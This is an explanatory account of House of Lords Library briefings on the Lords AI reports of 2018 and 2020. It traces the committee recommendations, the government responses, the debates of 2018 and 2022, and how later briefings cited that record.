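# House of Lords Library briefings on the Lords AI reports of 2018 and 2020

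## What the Lords Library does and why it covered these reports

The House of Lords Library is the research and information service of the upper chamber of the UK Parliament. On 17 May 2022 it published a briefing, "Artificial intelligence policy in the UK: Liaison Committee report", to prepare members for a debate eight days later. The briefing covered two reports by Lords committees, as Knowledge Hub's *Artificial intelligence policy in the UK* (2024) notes, and what the government had done about them. The temporary Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI Committee) published the first, "AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?", in April 2018. A select committee is a small group of members who question witnesses on a subject and publish recommendations, mostly to the government. The Lords Liaison Committee published the second, "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency", in December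 2020, and examined in it how far ministers had acted on the first.

### The Library and its briefings

The Library began in 1826 as a collection of law books, and for more than a century it mainly supported the judicial work of the House. Purvis (2017), in *Behind the scenes at the House of Lords Library*, traces the modern research service to a committee under Lord Eccles that reported in March 1977. Purvis, then the Library's head of research, wrote that it had about 45 staff, most of them librarians or researchers. In the previous year they had produced over 300 briefings and answered 3,816 enquiries.

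Briefings written in advance became the Library's main product only recently. Patrick Vollmer, the Lords Librarian, explained the change in an interview for PoliticsHome's *An open book*. When he joined in 2002, he was one of four researchers, and they spent most of their time on individual members' questions. As head of research from 2013, he had the staff prepare papers before debates. Routine enquiries fell because the answers were already in the papers, and the remaining questions became more technical.

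The Library now covers every major item of business in the House, according to the House of Lords Library's *Research Briefings*. Anyone can read the papers online, but the authors will discuss them only with members and their staff. MPs have their own research service.

Vollmer calls impartiality the Library's reason for being. The same paper goes to members who support the government, members who oppose it and crossbenchers, who belong to no party. If it argued a case, many of its readers would have reason to distrust it.

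The AI briefing of July 2023 is a good example of how the researchers do this. The House of Lords Library (2023) wrote it for a debate on 24 July, and it opens with the exact words of the motion, in which Lord Ravensdale, a crossbencher, invited the House to take note of advanced AI, its risks and possible approaches to regulation. Five numbered parts then cover definitions, benefits and risks, calls for faster regulation, the UK government's plans, and the approaches of the European Union and the United States. The researchers attribute most contested claims, using phrases such as "The government argues" or "Ministers contend". After describing the open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause in building the largest AI systems, they report the objection of BCS, the chartered institute for IT, that bad actors would ignore a pause. The briefing contains many recommendations,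 all made by others, and ends after the last of them without a conclusion of its own.

Researchers who attribute opinions to others still have to choose whom to quote. The last section of the same briefing, on lessons for the UK, relies on a single document, a joint report by the former Labour prime minister Sir Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader Lord Hague. The briefing includes a reply to the pause letter, but that section has no reply to the Blair and Hague proposals. Readers may therefore want to check whose opinions such a paper includes, even if they trust it to leave out the Library's own.

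The House of Lords Library labels many of its briefings "In Focus". It uses this label for papers on a topic and "Research Briefing" for papers on a bill. *Is AI weakening the value of a university degree?* (2026) has the usual parts: a date, subject tags, a named author, a one-paragraph summary, a list of contents and an estimated reading time (five minutes). It also has three short sections and 30 numbered notes. The "In Focus" series covers committee reports too. One recent title is "Space economy and the UK: Lords UK Engagement with Space Committee report". Like the May 2022 title, it gives the policy area first and the report after the colon.

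### From report to debate

The House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Committee was a special inquiry committee. The House appoints this type of committee to examine one subject, and it ends when it reports. According to the AI Committee's page, it reported and ended on the same day, 16 April 2018.

Ministers then reply in writing. Government guidance, the Osmotherly Rules, sets a target of two months, which the Lords Procedure Committee restated in 2018 in *Private notice questions timing*. After a member complained about late government responses, the committee arranged for the House's business papers to show the status of responses.

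A debate comes next, on a date that the whips, who manage party business, agree with the House's committee staff. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, then Leader of the House, described this practice in January 2015, in an exchange that Parallel Parliament's *Select Committee Reports* (2015) reproduces from Hansard, the official record. She said that some committees want the government's answer before the debate and others do not wait, and that there was "no hard and fast rule".

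The usual motion is that the House "takes note" of the report. Members can discuss the subject at length, and a minister replies, but the House decides nothing. Lord Brabazon of Tara contrasted this with reports from the House's own Procedure Committee, whose recommendations take effect when the House agrees to the report (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2011). The recommendations in the AI reports were mostly for ministers, and no vote in the Lords could have carried those out. A take-note debate can make a minister account for progress in public, but only if the members who speak know what the committee asked for, what the government promised and what has happened since. A briefing can give them that information.

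### Why the Liaison Committee went back to the subject

Once a special inquiry committee has closed, nobody has the job of following up its recommendations. The Hansard Society, a charity that studies Parliament, saw this as a weakness, and its proposals included stronger follow-up (PSA Parliaments, 2018). Lord McFall of Alcluith, who chaired the Lords Liaison Committee, accepted the criticism when he presented a review of the committee system to the House in October 2019, citing "limited capacity for follow-up once the committee had disbanded" (Parallel Parliament, *Review of Investigative and Scrutiny Committees (Liaison Committee Report)*, 2019).

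His remedy is to bring back part of the old committee for a short time. The former chair asks the Liaison Committee to reopen the subject. If it agrees, it co-opts the former chair and three former members and holds two or three evidence sessions, as UK Parliament's *New Select Committee on Public Services proposed* sets out. It then publishes a short report, to which the government must also respond.

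AI was the first subject to go through this procedure, according to WiredGov's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence*. The attendance list for 14 October 2020 in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* (2020) names Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the AI Committee, and four of its former members, one more than the plan allowed. The practice has continued, and UK Parliament's *What did Lords Select Committees do in 2024/25?* still says that the Liaison Committee does follow-up work because special inquiry committees close.

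The House of Commons also has a Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. It questions the Prime Minister, usually three times a year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Liaison Committee (Commons)*. The Lords committee instead divides resources among the select committees of its own House, reviews their work and considers requests for new temporary ones, as set out in the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Review of investigative and scrutiny committees* (2020). The co-opted members mattered because the Lords committee had no standing expertise in AI.

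### Three government bodies

The reports, the government's replies and the briefings repeatedly mention three bodies. One was the Office for AI, the government unit that coordinated AI policy and oversaw the National AI Strategy of 2021. By 2023 it was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) reported that the department's disbandment was the subject of an urgent question in the Lords in July 2026.

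The AI Council was a non-statutory committee of outside experts that advised ministers from 2019 to 2023. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) advised the government on the ethics of data and AI. Its chair, Roger Taylor, told the Liaison Committee in October 2020 that its first task was to monitor how people use AI and to find barriers to adoption and gaps in regulation. The Bishop of Oxford, one of the members who questioned him that day, was a founding member of the CDEI's board.

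### The timeline and its gaps

| Date | Event | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | The House appoints the AI Committee | |
| 16 April 2018 | The AI Committee publishes its report and closes | 10 months after its appointment |
| June 2018 | The government responds | About 2 months after the report |
| November 2018 | The House debates the report | 7 months after the report |
| 18 December 2020 | The Lords Liaison Committee publishes its follow-up report | 32 months after the first report |
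| 22 February 2021 | The government responds | 2 months after the follow-up report |
| 17 May 2022 | The Library publishes its briefing | Almost 15 months after that response |
| 25 May 2022 | Members debate the follow-up report | 17 months after its publication |
| 18 July 2023 | The Library publishes a new AI briefing, for a debate on 24 July | 14 months after the previous briefing |
| 8 January 2026 | Members hold a short debate on the safety of advanced AI, with another Library briefing | Almost 30 months after the July 2023 briefing |

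The written responses arrived more or less on time. UK Government's *Government response to AI in the UK* (2021) missed the two-month target by four days. Debates took longer. The review that created the follow-up procedure also recommended that the House should usually debate a committee's report within three months, but the first report produced under the procedure waited 17 months. Parliament's log, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee*, dates the whole follow-up from 30 September 2020 to 25 May 2022, so most of that time was spent waiting for the debate.

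A delay of that length changes what a briefing has to contain. A summary and the government's reply would be nearly enough for a report three months old, but by May 2022 the reply was itself 15 months old. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The UK had published its National AI Strategy on 22 September 2021, eight months before the Lords debated a report that called for a national strategy. Lord Clement-Jones, who opened the debate, therefore set out the committee's conclusions, the government's response and the position since, under five headings. He said he was trying "to hit a moving target" (transcript on Parallel Parliament, 2022).

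The Library's researchers dealt with the problem from their first sentence. Their opening summary, which survives in AI Standards Hub's *Artificial intelligence policy in the UK* (2022), begins with the government's view that AI has "huge potential to rewrite the rules of entire industries" and its ambition to make the country an "AI superpower", and then turns to the committee. The first phrase comes from the National AI Strategy, which was published nine months after the report under debate.

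Lord Bilimoria, a crossbencher, used both phrases in the debate, in nearly the same wording as the Library's summary. He said they were in the Liaison Committee report, but the dates mean they cannot both have been. He did not name the Library, but its briefing has "Liaison Committee report" in the title and is the likely source. The mistake did no harm, but it suggests how easily a member reading quickly before a debate can confuse old findings with newer policy, and so how important the dates in a briefing are.

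In December 2020 the Liaison Committee wanted the AI Council to identify the industries most at risk from AI, according to UK Parliament's *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report* (2020). By July 2023 ministers were closing the council, and the Library had to tell members this in its next AI briefing.

Members can raise AI without waiting for a debate on a committee report. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron did so through a question for short debate, in which a member puts a question to the government and others speak on it, with no report before the House. The House of Lords Library wrote its briefing around his question, and Parallel Parliament (2026) has the transcript of the debate.

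In October 2026 Lord Nagaraju, a Labour member, asked whether the House's procedures could keep pace with AI development, and whether the House might try a regular slot for questions on the subject. Lord Ponsonby of Shulbrede, the Senior Deputy Speaker, replied in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that topical, urgent and written questions already gave members the flexibility they needed. He wrote that the Procedure and Privileges Committee had no plans for a regular AI slot but would consider proposals from members.

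## The 2018 report, the government's response and the November 2018 debate

### The inquiry and its main conclusion

The House of Lords asked its Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to study what advances in AI would mean for the economy, ethics and society. The committee's 13 members received 223 written submissions and questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions, according to its report, *AI in the UK* (2018). They also visited DeepMind, the London AI company owned by Google, and took a lesson in programming a neural network, a kind of software that learns from examples.

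Most of the report concerns "narrow" AI, meaning systems that do specific tasks. In 2018 the members saw little or no progress towards machines with a person's general abilities, and they thought the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Their 74 numbered conclusions and recommendations therefore deal with topics such as access to data, skills, visas, competition and the health service.

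The committee concluded that the UK could be a world leader in AI, and that the best way to do this was to put ethics at the centre of AI's development and use. UK Parliament announced this on publication day in *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018). The committee's reasoning was partly financial. Some witnesses had compared the UK with the United States and China, where companies and governments were investing many billions. Jérôme Pesenti, who had co-written a review of the AI industry for the government in 2017, told the committee that a smaller country could not be the best at everything. The committee agreed, and called vague statements about the UK "leading" in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful".

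The committee thought the UK could take a role in AI ethics that no other country had taken. It considered the US administration relatively uninterested in AI and saw few signs that China wanted to limit intrusive uses by the state. The UK had strong computer science and humanities departments, leading law firms and a long history of diplomacy. The committee admitted that British principles would achieve nothing if the rest of the world followed different ones, so it asked the government to hold a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to develop a common ethical framework.

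### The government's response

Ministers published their reply on 28 June 2018, 12 days after the two-month target. The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018, command paper Cm 9645) reprints the recommendations, singly or in groups, with the answers underneath, so omissions are easy to find. For example, the answer to the request for a global summit consists of two paragraphs about new government bodies and funding, neither of which mentions a summit.

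Near the end, ministers acknowledged that they had "answered in part or omitted" the nine recommendations about the CDEI. The government was still setting up the centre and planned to consult on its role, so it did not want to commit the centre to particular projects. The nine included the proposals for an AI code, for coordination and for finding gaps in regulation.

### The AI code

The committee suggested five principles as the starting point for a code:

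1. Developers should create AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should operate on principles of intelligibility and fairness.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken the privacy or data rights of individuals, families or communities.
4. Every citizen has a right to an education that lets them flourish mentally, emotionally and economically alongside AI.
5. AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings.

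Several companies already had their own principles. IBM had three and Sage, an accounting software company, had five. The committee doubted that separate codes would be enough. When members asked Timothy Lanfear of the chip company Nvidia how it made sure that staff followed its principles, he struggled to answer. Mike Lynch, another witness, argued that voluntary measures could not work because people disagreed about what was acceptable, and that only law and regulation would work.

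The committee chose a middle course. It wanted the CDEI to draw up one code for public and private organisations, "with a degree of urgency", with help from the AI Council and the Alan Turing Institute, the national research centre for data science and AI. The code would have no legal force at first. An outside body, possibly the CDEI, would check whether signatories were following it, and could withdraw its seal of approval in extreme cases. Parliament could later use the code as a basis for legislation.

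The government pointed to the work of the CDEI, which had barely started. Ministers wrote that the CDEI would "identify the measures needed" to improve the use of data and AI, and would choose its projects after the consultation. They did not promise a code or comment individually on any of the five principles, saying only that many of the ethical themes in this area were "not inherently new or unique". The same two paragraphs are repeated word for word in the closing passage about the CDEI.

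### Regulation

Some witnesses thought existing law was enough to regulate AI, some wanted immediate action, and others preferred to proceed in cautious stages. The Law Society of England and Wales saw no obvious need for new legislation while AI was in its infancy. The Foundation for Responsible Robotics wanted quick action because nobody could guarantee that algorithms were unbiased. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, asked for a supervisory body to examine the technology. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey objected that companies could avoid AI-specific rules by no longer calling their products AI.

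The committee noted that few witnesses could say which specific rules they wanted. It concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. It did not propose a separate AI regulator, but said the plans for the CDEI could serve as a blueprint if the country ever needed one. The committee limited its conclusion on regulation to "this stage", and calls for an AI regulator grew in later years.

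This was the clearest acceptance of the four, and an easy one, because the committee was advising the government against doing something. Ministers wrote, "The Government agrees with the recommendation," and announced a ministerial working group to look for areas where regulation needed to adapt.

The committee also expected AI to add substantially to regulators' work, and asked the government to seek advice from the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, on whether they had enough resources. It was especially concerned about the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. In reply, the government cited the £10 million Regulators' Pioneer Fund and £9 million for the CDEI, but did not mention the National Audit Office. The fund was for developing new approaches to emerging technologies, not for covering a larger everyday workload. The government had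 already announced it in the 2017 Budget, and the committee had already welcomed it.

### Coordination among the new bodies

During the inquiry the government announced the AI Council, the Office for AI and the CDEI, and gave the Alan Turing Institute its national role in AI. Even before those announcements, one witness, Nicola Perrin, had complained of "a proliferation of different bodies". To address this, the committee recommended putting the Office for AI in charge of coordination. The new bodies would jointly agree their work programmes every quarter, and the office would write a national policy framework. The committee also asked for clarity about which Cabinet member was responsible for the framework, and for an annual progress report to Parliament.

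The government accepted this in part. In the key sentence of the reply, ministers express support for the Alan Turing Institute and add that the institute agrees that coordination among the bodies in this field "is vital". The institute was itself one of the bodies that needed coordinating. Ministers did refer to the "coordination efforts" of the Office for AI, so they seem to have accepted that it would coordinate the bodies. Most of the remaining text concerns the institute's funding, staff and foreign partners. Ministers did not respond directly on the quarterly agreements, the policy framework or the responsible minister. On annual reports, they said that existing arrangements under the government's Industrial Strategy applied and might need updating later.

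### The definition of autonomous weapons

The committee disagreed most sharply with the government over the definition of an autonomous system. In guidance from September 2017, the Ministry of Defence had distinguished "automated" systems, which follow a predefined set of rules, from "autonomous" ones, which had to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". The committee compared this with the definitions used by eight other states, most of them NATO members, which were all based on how much control a human has. The United States, for example, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

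The definition determines which weapons a policy covers. A drone that searches an area and attacks whatever matches a programmed description would be autonomous under the US definition but could be merely automated under the British one. The ministry had stated that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but that commitment excludes very little if the term applies only to machines with something like understanding. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at the University of Sheffield, told the committee that the bar was so high as to be meaningless. Major Kitty McKendrick, a visiting fellow at the think tank Chatham House, was closer to the ministry's view and would not call a weapon genuinely autonomous if it followed a predictable program to look for certain features.

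The committee recommended that the UK adopt a definition the same as, or similar to, those used by other countries, and that a panel of military and AI experts agree the wording within eight months. The government refused. The Ministry of Defence had "no plans to change the definition", and ministers noted that a United Nations group of government experts had yet to agree on one. The reply did not address the committee's argument that the UK's unusual position was making international agreement harder to reach.

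### The debate of 19 November 2018

After the government responded, UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) announced that the House would schedule a debate. The debate took place almost five months later and lasted about three and a half hours, according to Hansard (2018). Searches found no Library briefing written for the debate, though one may exist.

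Members needed a summary. Lord Stevenson (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, admitted that he had "rather struggled" with the report and that some of the evidence was beyond him. He credited the chair's opening speech with making the report clear. The speech was a good summary, but the chair had led the inquiry and was now judging the government's reply to it.

Lord Clement-Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, called the result "a mixed scorecard". He was pleased that ministers accepted the need for public trust and an ethical approach, that they had committed to a national retraining scheme, and that the CDEI had a chair and was starting studies of bias and microtargeting. But he described the AI Sector Deal, a support package of up to £950 million, as only a start towards a national framework. He found the Department for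 Education defensive about skills shortages. The Department of Health had given only qualified support to transparency because it feared that too much emphasis on explaining AI decisions could deny patients useful technology. He called the Ministry of Defence's position on weapons "deeply worrying".

Clement-Jones's list of disappointments was incomplete. The committee had asked the government to reserve part of a £2.5 billion investment fund for small AI companies, and ministers had replied that they could not reserve it for any one sector. He described the request in his speech but did not tell the House that ministers had refused it.

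Stevenson, who closed for the Labour opposition and had not served on the committee, was harsher. He thought the response did "not quite match up to the quality of the report". He found that its answer on broadband and mobile networks was a list of earlier funding announcements. He complained of a "confusion of bodies" and said he could not work out from the response how they fitted together. He called the Alan Turing Institute new, though it dated from 2015. He argued that ministers had missed the purpose of the proposed AI code, which was to give companies and the country a competitive advantage through clear expectations. He said ministers had broadly accepted the committee's principles, but there were "very few examples of actions" to deliver them.

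The written response supports most of this criticism, but he overstated it when he said that ministers had not dealt with the risk of greater inequality. They had answered the request for a plan, though only with one thin paragraph that mentioned skills training and the Social Mobility Commission, a public body that was then looking for a new chair.

Lord Browne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, spoke only about autonomous weapons. He declared an interest as a consultant to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security organisation. He mainly criticised the government's reason for waiting. The UN experts had met in Geneva in August, had failed to agree on a definition and, as in the two previous years, had recommended meeting again. "I suggest to the Government that this expert discussion will never end," he told the House. He wanted the states party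 to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the experts meet, to begin proper negotiations on keeping weapons under human control.

The committee had proposed a panel of military and AI experts, but Browne thought the public and both Houses of Parliament should take part too. The committee had also said that the subject deserved a full inquiry, and he asked the Lords to set one up straight after the debate. The House held an inquiry into AI in weapons some years later.

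Lord Henley, a business minister, replied for the government in about 20 minutes (*Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report)*, 2018). He organised his speech around the four main recommendations of the government-commissioned review by Pesenti and the computer scientist Dame Wendy Hall, rather than the themes of the committee's report. This structure suited subjects on which the government had something to announce, such as research funding. Weapons did not fit it, and he reached them just before he ran out of time. He said that the government would "continue to engage across government and internationally", and that he did not want to go much further. He also took Browne to be asking for a government inquiry, although Browne had asked for one by the House.

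On regulation, Henley recalled that the law once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of early motor cars, and that governments dropped the rule because it held the industry back. He expected the CDEI to publish its strategy the following spring and to advise on gaps in the rules, but he did not say whether it would write the AI code. Four speakers had raised Google's decision, announced the week before, to absorb DeepMind's health business, which had received 1.6 million patient records from a London hospital trust. Henley mentioned DeepMind only as one of the well-known companies based in the UK.

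Henley's answer on visas is an example of the habit Stevenson had complained about. Lord Hollick, a member of the committee, had welcomed the doubling of visas for exceptional talent and asked what else the government was considering. Henley replied that the government had doubled the number, to about 2,000. In April the committee had already known about that increase and had feared it would not be enough.

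Henley gave the government's response "five or six out of 10", or perhaps a little more, since the chair was generous. The House then agreed the motion. In closing, Clement-Jones asked members to come back to AI because the subject was moving so quickly, perhaps through one of the House's other committees instead of another temporary one.

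## The 2020 follow-up report and the Library's briefing of May 2022

The Lords Liaison Committee's follow-up began with a letter from the Senior Deputy Speaker to the science minister about the AI Committee's work. He sent it on 27 February 2020 and the minister replied on 16 September, according to UK Parliament's log of the inquiry. The Liaison Committee published "AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency" three months later.

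The members praised the government for setting up "a considered range of bodies" to advise it on AI, but wanted those bodies to work together better. In 2018 the AI Committee had proposed ethical principles for a code. By 2020 the members believed people broadly agreed on the need for ethical AI, and that the government should concentrate on the practical question of how to put ethics into the systems that companies build and use.

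### The requests and the government's answers

Two ministers, Caroline Dinenage and Amanda Solloway, replied on 22 February 2021 in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The title names the wrong committee, since the AI Committee had closed almost three years earlier. These were the main requests and answers:

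| The Liaison Committee's request | The ministers' answer |
|---|---|
| A Cabinet committee to direct AI policy | Several departments share the responsibility; a national strategy would consider the question |
| A five-year AI strategy, which the Cabinet committee would commission and approve | The government is considering the AI Council's proposal for a national strategy |
| A chief data officer, immediately | Three senior digital appointments, none with that title |
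| National ethical standards from the CDEI | Guidance already exists; the CDEI's future role is under review |
| A training scheme for people who will work alongside AI | A list of existing skills programmes |
| A training course for regulators by July 2021 | A group of regulators will consider what training they need |
| A definition of autonomous weapons in line with other countries' | The UK has accepted NATO's definition of "autonomous" but has none for autonomous weapons |

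The committee had written that coordination "must start at the top". Ministers replied that two departments shared AI policy for the wider economy, and that the Government Digital Service, which answered to a Cabinet Office minister, promoted AI within government. The committee wanted a Cabinet committee because so many bodies were involved, but ministers presented the shared responsibility as a strength.

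The government had already promised in 2017 to appoint a chief data officer by 2020. In a 2019 report reproduced by WiredGov, the Commons Public Accounts Committee complained that the government had not yet done so, and the Cabinet Office explained that it wanted the right conditions in place first. Dinenage and Solloway did not mention the promise. They named the new heads of the Government Digital Service and of a new Central Digital and Data Office, and wrote that these leaders were reviewing the government's digital and data work. The government eventually created the post, and the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) lists Aimee Smith as Government Chief Data Officer.

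The committee wanted the CDEI's standards to consist of two frameworks, one covering the development of AI, including prejudice and bias, and the other its use by policymakers and businesses. In 2018 ministers had put off a decision on the AI code until they had consulted on the CDEI's role. In 2021 they were consulting on its role again, as part of the National Data Strategy. The functions they planned for it were monitoring AI, working with partners and testing possible interventions, and did not include setting standards. Ministers also pointed to existing guidance for the public sector, which could not serve as standards for private companies.

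The committee had found "no clear sense" of what AI would do to jobs. In reply, ministers cited an Office for National Statistics estimate that about 7.5% of UK jobs were at high risk of automation, and a World Economic Forum prediction that automation and AI would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 but create 133 million. They also listed programmes such as a £2.5 billion National Skills Fund, £8 million for digital boot camps, and AI apprenticeships. Some of these could help a worker whose job AI had changed, but none was the specific scheme the committee had requested. Ministers did not respond to the proposal that the AI Council identify the industries most at risk.

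Officials seem to have copied parts of the response from older announcements. One passage describes the expansion of an online skills toolkit as happening "today". Another describes a visa route that "will open on 20 February", although the route opened on that date in 2020, a year before the response came out.

The course for regulators was the committee's only request with a precise deadline. The committee wanted the Information Commissioner's Office to prepare it and the Office for AI to monitor how many regulators took it up. Ministers set no date and passed the idea to a working group of 32 regulators and other organisations, which "may" decide on a course.

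Ministers changed their position most on weapons. In June 2018 the Ministry of Defence had refused to change its definition, under which an autonomous system had to understand "higher-level intent and direction". It now used NATO's definition, in which an autonomous system "decides and acts to accomplish desired goals" within set limits and may do so unpredictably. The system must act on acquired knowledge and an "evolving situational awareness", but the definition does not mention understanding intent.

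But the committee had asked about autonomous weapons in particular, and the ministry had no working definition of those. The response includes a table of definitions from the United States, France, the Non-Aligned Movement and the International Committee of the Red Cross, in which the UK's entry is "No operative definition." Ministers argued, correctly, that states had not agreed on a common definition the UK could adopt, but the United States and France had each written their own.

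### From a five-year strategy to a ten-year strategy

The government's position on the five-year strategy changed twice within seven months, so its answer is easy to summarise inaccurately. On 22 February 2021 ministers wrote that they were "currently considering" the AI Council's recommendation of a national strategy. They did not agree to a strategy or a Cabinet committee. The law firm Slaughter and May accurately titled its piece on the response *UK Government non-committal on Select Committee's recommendations regarding AI strategy*.

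Oliver Dowden, the Digital Secretary, made the commitment less than three weeks later, promising a strategy by the end of the year in the UK government's March 2021 announcement, *New strategy to unleash the transformational power of Artificial Intelligence*. The government published its *National AI Strategy* on 22 September 2021, with a ten-year plan "to make Britain a global AI superpower". Its three aims were to invest in the long-term needs of the AI sector, spread the benefits across industries and regions, and get the governance of AI right.

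It is accurate to say that the government "refused" the committee's request in February, because ministers agreed to neither of the two things the committee asked for. The word is too strong if it suggests that ministers rejected the idea of a strategy, since they had left it open. It is also accurate to say that the government "later delivered it in another form", because it published a written national strategy. But the strategy covered ten years instead of five, and it came from the Digital Secretary, whereas the committee had wanted a Cabinet committee to commission and approve it.

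In May 2022, a member who had read only about the refusal might have thought that the UK still had no AI strategy, while one who had read only about the delivery might have thought that the Lords had got what they wanted. A fair summary needs both dates, the difference in length, and a separate statement about the Cabinet committee. A short version could be that in February 2021 ministers said they were considering a national strategy but did not agree to a Cabinet committee, and that in September they published a ten-year strategy.

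The AI Council also recommended a strategy, in its Roadmap of January 2021, a month after the Liaison Committee did, so the Lords should not get all the credit. Dowden's announcement mentions the council's recommendations but not the committee's, and the council's chair, Tabitha Goldstaub, welcomed it as the adoption of the Roadmap's main proposal. The committee may have added to the pressure, but the announcement is better evidence of the council's influence than of the committee's.

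Lord Clement-Jones, the former chair of the AI Committee, told the House in May 2022 that the government, in its response, had not agreed to a Cabinet committee but had committed to a strategy. He was right about the Cabinet committee, but the government did not commit to a strategy until March, after that response.

### The Library's briefing

Two catalogue entries and a sentence in a later Library paper briefly describe the briefing that the Library published on 17 May 2022. None of them names the briefing's author or includes its summaries of the government's responses, so they do not show whether the briefing called the February answer on the strategy a refusal, a delay or something else.

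The AI Standards Hub's catalogue reproduces the opening of the Library's briefing. The briefing begins with two sentences on the government's ambitions for AI, then gives the date of the debate and describes the report as one that "examined the government's implementation of AI policy".

That description is a little too broad. The Liaison Committee examined progress on the recommendations of the 2018 report, according to UK Parliament's announcement of December 2020. The strategy behind the government's current ambitions did not yet exist when the committee reported, but a reader who has just read two sentences about those ambitions could easily suppose that the committee had assessed it. The fuller text may well have made the order of events clear.

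Cataloguers have also had trouble classifying the briefing. The AI Standards Hub files it under "Reports, resolutions, and position papers", although the Library takes no positions. Knowledge Hub's entry describes the Library as sharing "a liaison committee's report" and labels the link a progress report. Lord Bilimoria made a similar mistake in the debate. The title probably contributes to the confusion, because it ends with "Liaison Committee report" and omits the word "briefing".

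In July 2023 the House of Lords Library published a briefing mainly on reports from that year. It referred members to the May 2022 paper for earlier "publications and milestones", including the work of the AI Committee, so the May 2022 paper seems to have covered more than the two Lords reports. That paper came out too early to cover the second half of 2022, when the government began consulting on how to regulate AI.

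### The debate of 25 May 2022

Members debated the report in Grand Committee, which meets away from the main chamber. Ten spoke, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones credited the government for the strategy, whose objectives he called "absolutely spot on", and for regulators' joint work to build expertise in auditing algorithms. He also welcomed new loans for adult education.

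Clement-Jones's complaints were mostly about putting policy into practice. The government had published a framework for automated decisions in the public sector and a standard for openness about algorithms, but he saw no mechanism to make central or local government comply. It also had guidelines for buying AI, but the Procurement Bill, which members were then debating in the main chamber, contained nothing relevant to them. In February 2021 ministers had told the committee that UK researchers would have access to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme. Fifteen months later researchers still had no access, and he warned that this could badly damage the country's standing in research.

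Lord Clement-Jones had also changed his view on regulation. The Liaison Committee had written in 2020 that rules cutting across all sectors could not yet deal with the challenges of AI. He now wanted "some horizontality", especially on accountability and transparency, partly because the EU's AI Act would apply beyond the EU's borders and British companies would have to meet some of its requirements anyway. Lord Evans of Weardale, who chaired the Committee on Standards in Public Life, still preferred to leave most regulation to the bodies responsible for each sector. He argued that AI would become part of every industry and that regulators should treat it as part of that industry's normal business.

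Lord Browne of Ladyton thought the response on weapons was enough to justify the report's warning about complacency. He drew a comparison with the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software was used to prosecute more than 900 sub-postmasters. Courts had presumed that the computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise. Browne argued that the law must make the opposite presumption about machines that can kill, or else keep them under meaningful human control.

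The Bishop of Oxford assessed the government against the five principles in the 2018 report and judged it weakest on education. He asked for much more spending to teach the public about AI, and for help for parents and workers.

Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay replied for the government (Hansard, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*, 2022). He presented the National AI Strategy as the main progress since the response and promised an action plan on how the government was carrying it out. He said a white paper on AI governance would follow "later this year", but it did not appear until March 2023. He also said the government was considering whether to adopt cross-sector principles, which was close to what Clement-Jones wanted. He did not mention a Cabinet committee or Horizon Europe.

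On skills, Parkinson first repeated figures that ministers had given in February 2021, which were 2,500 postgraduate conversion courses and 1,000 scholarships. He then announced 2,000 more scholarships and 1,000 more PhD places. On procurement, he said the government had put its guidelines into practice through an official marketplace for AI services, but he did not explain why the bill left the guidelines out. He told Browne that a defence AI strategy and a new statement on autonomous weapons would appear that summer.

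Clement-Jones and Parkinson gave different accounts of progress on data trusts, legal arrangements under which an independent body looks after data on behalf of others. The committee had asked the government to speed up work on them. Clement-Jones saw "too little recent progress", while Parkinson pointed to pilots by the Open Data Institute and by an initiative at the University of Cambridge. Data trusts were still at the pilot stage five years after a government-commissioned review proposed them in 2017.

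In his closing speech, Clement-Jones called the minister's reply elegant but said members always wanted "stronger meat". He was most concerned about public trust, and gave the example of Professor Goldacre, who had just written a review of health data for the Department of Health. The year before, Goldacre had opted out of sharing his own GP records because he was not convinced they would be safe.

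## How later Library briefings took up the record

The Library's next general briefing on AI, published on 18 July 2023, covered calls for regulation only from the start of that year because the subject was moving fast. It referred readers to the May 2022 briefing for the earlier history.

In its briefing for the January 2026 debate on keeping advanced AI under control, the House of Lords Library refers members to its 2023 briefing for more detail on AI's benefits and risks. It does not mention the 2018 or 2020 report in the text or in any of the 44 notes. To find out what the AI Committee had recommended, a member starting from this briefing would have had to open the 2023 one, notice the reference to the 2022 briefing at the start of its third part, and follow that briefing to the reports.

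### Referring to a report instead of summarising it

There were reasonable grounds for leaving the reports out of the 2026 briefing. It takes about 15 minutes to read, and Lord Fairfax's question was about systems that might escape human control. The AI Committee had written mostly about narrow AI, so a fair summary of its report would have taken up much of that time with other subjects. Citing an existing summary can also protect accuracy, because rewriting an account of a changing policy risks introducing errors such as a missing date.

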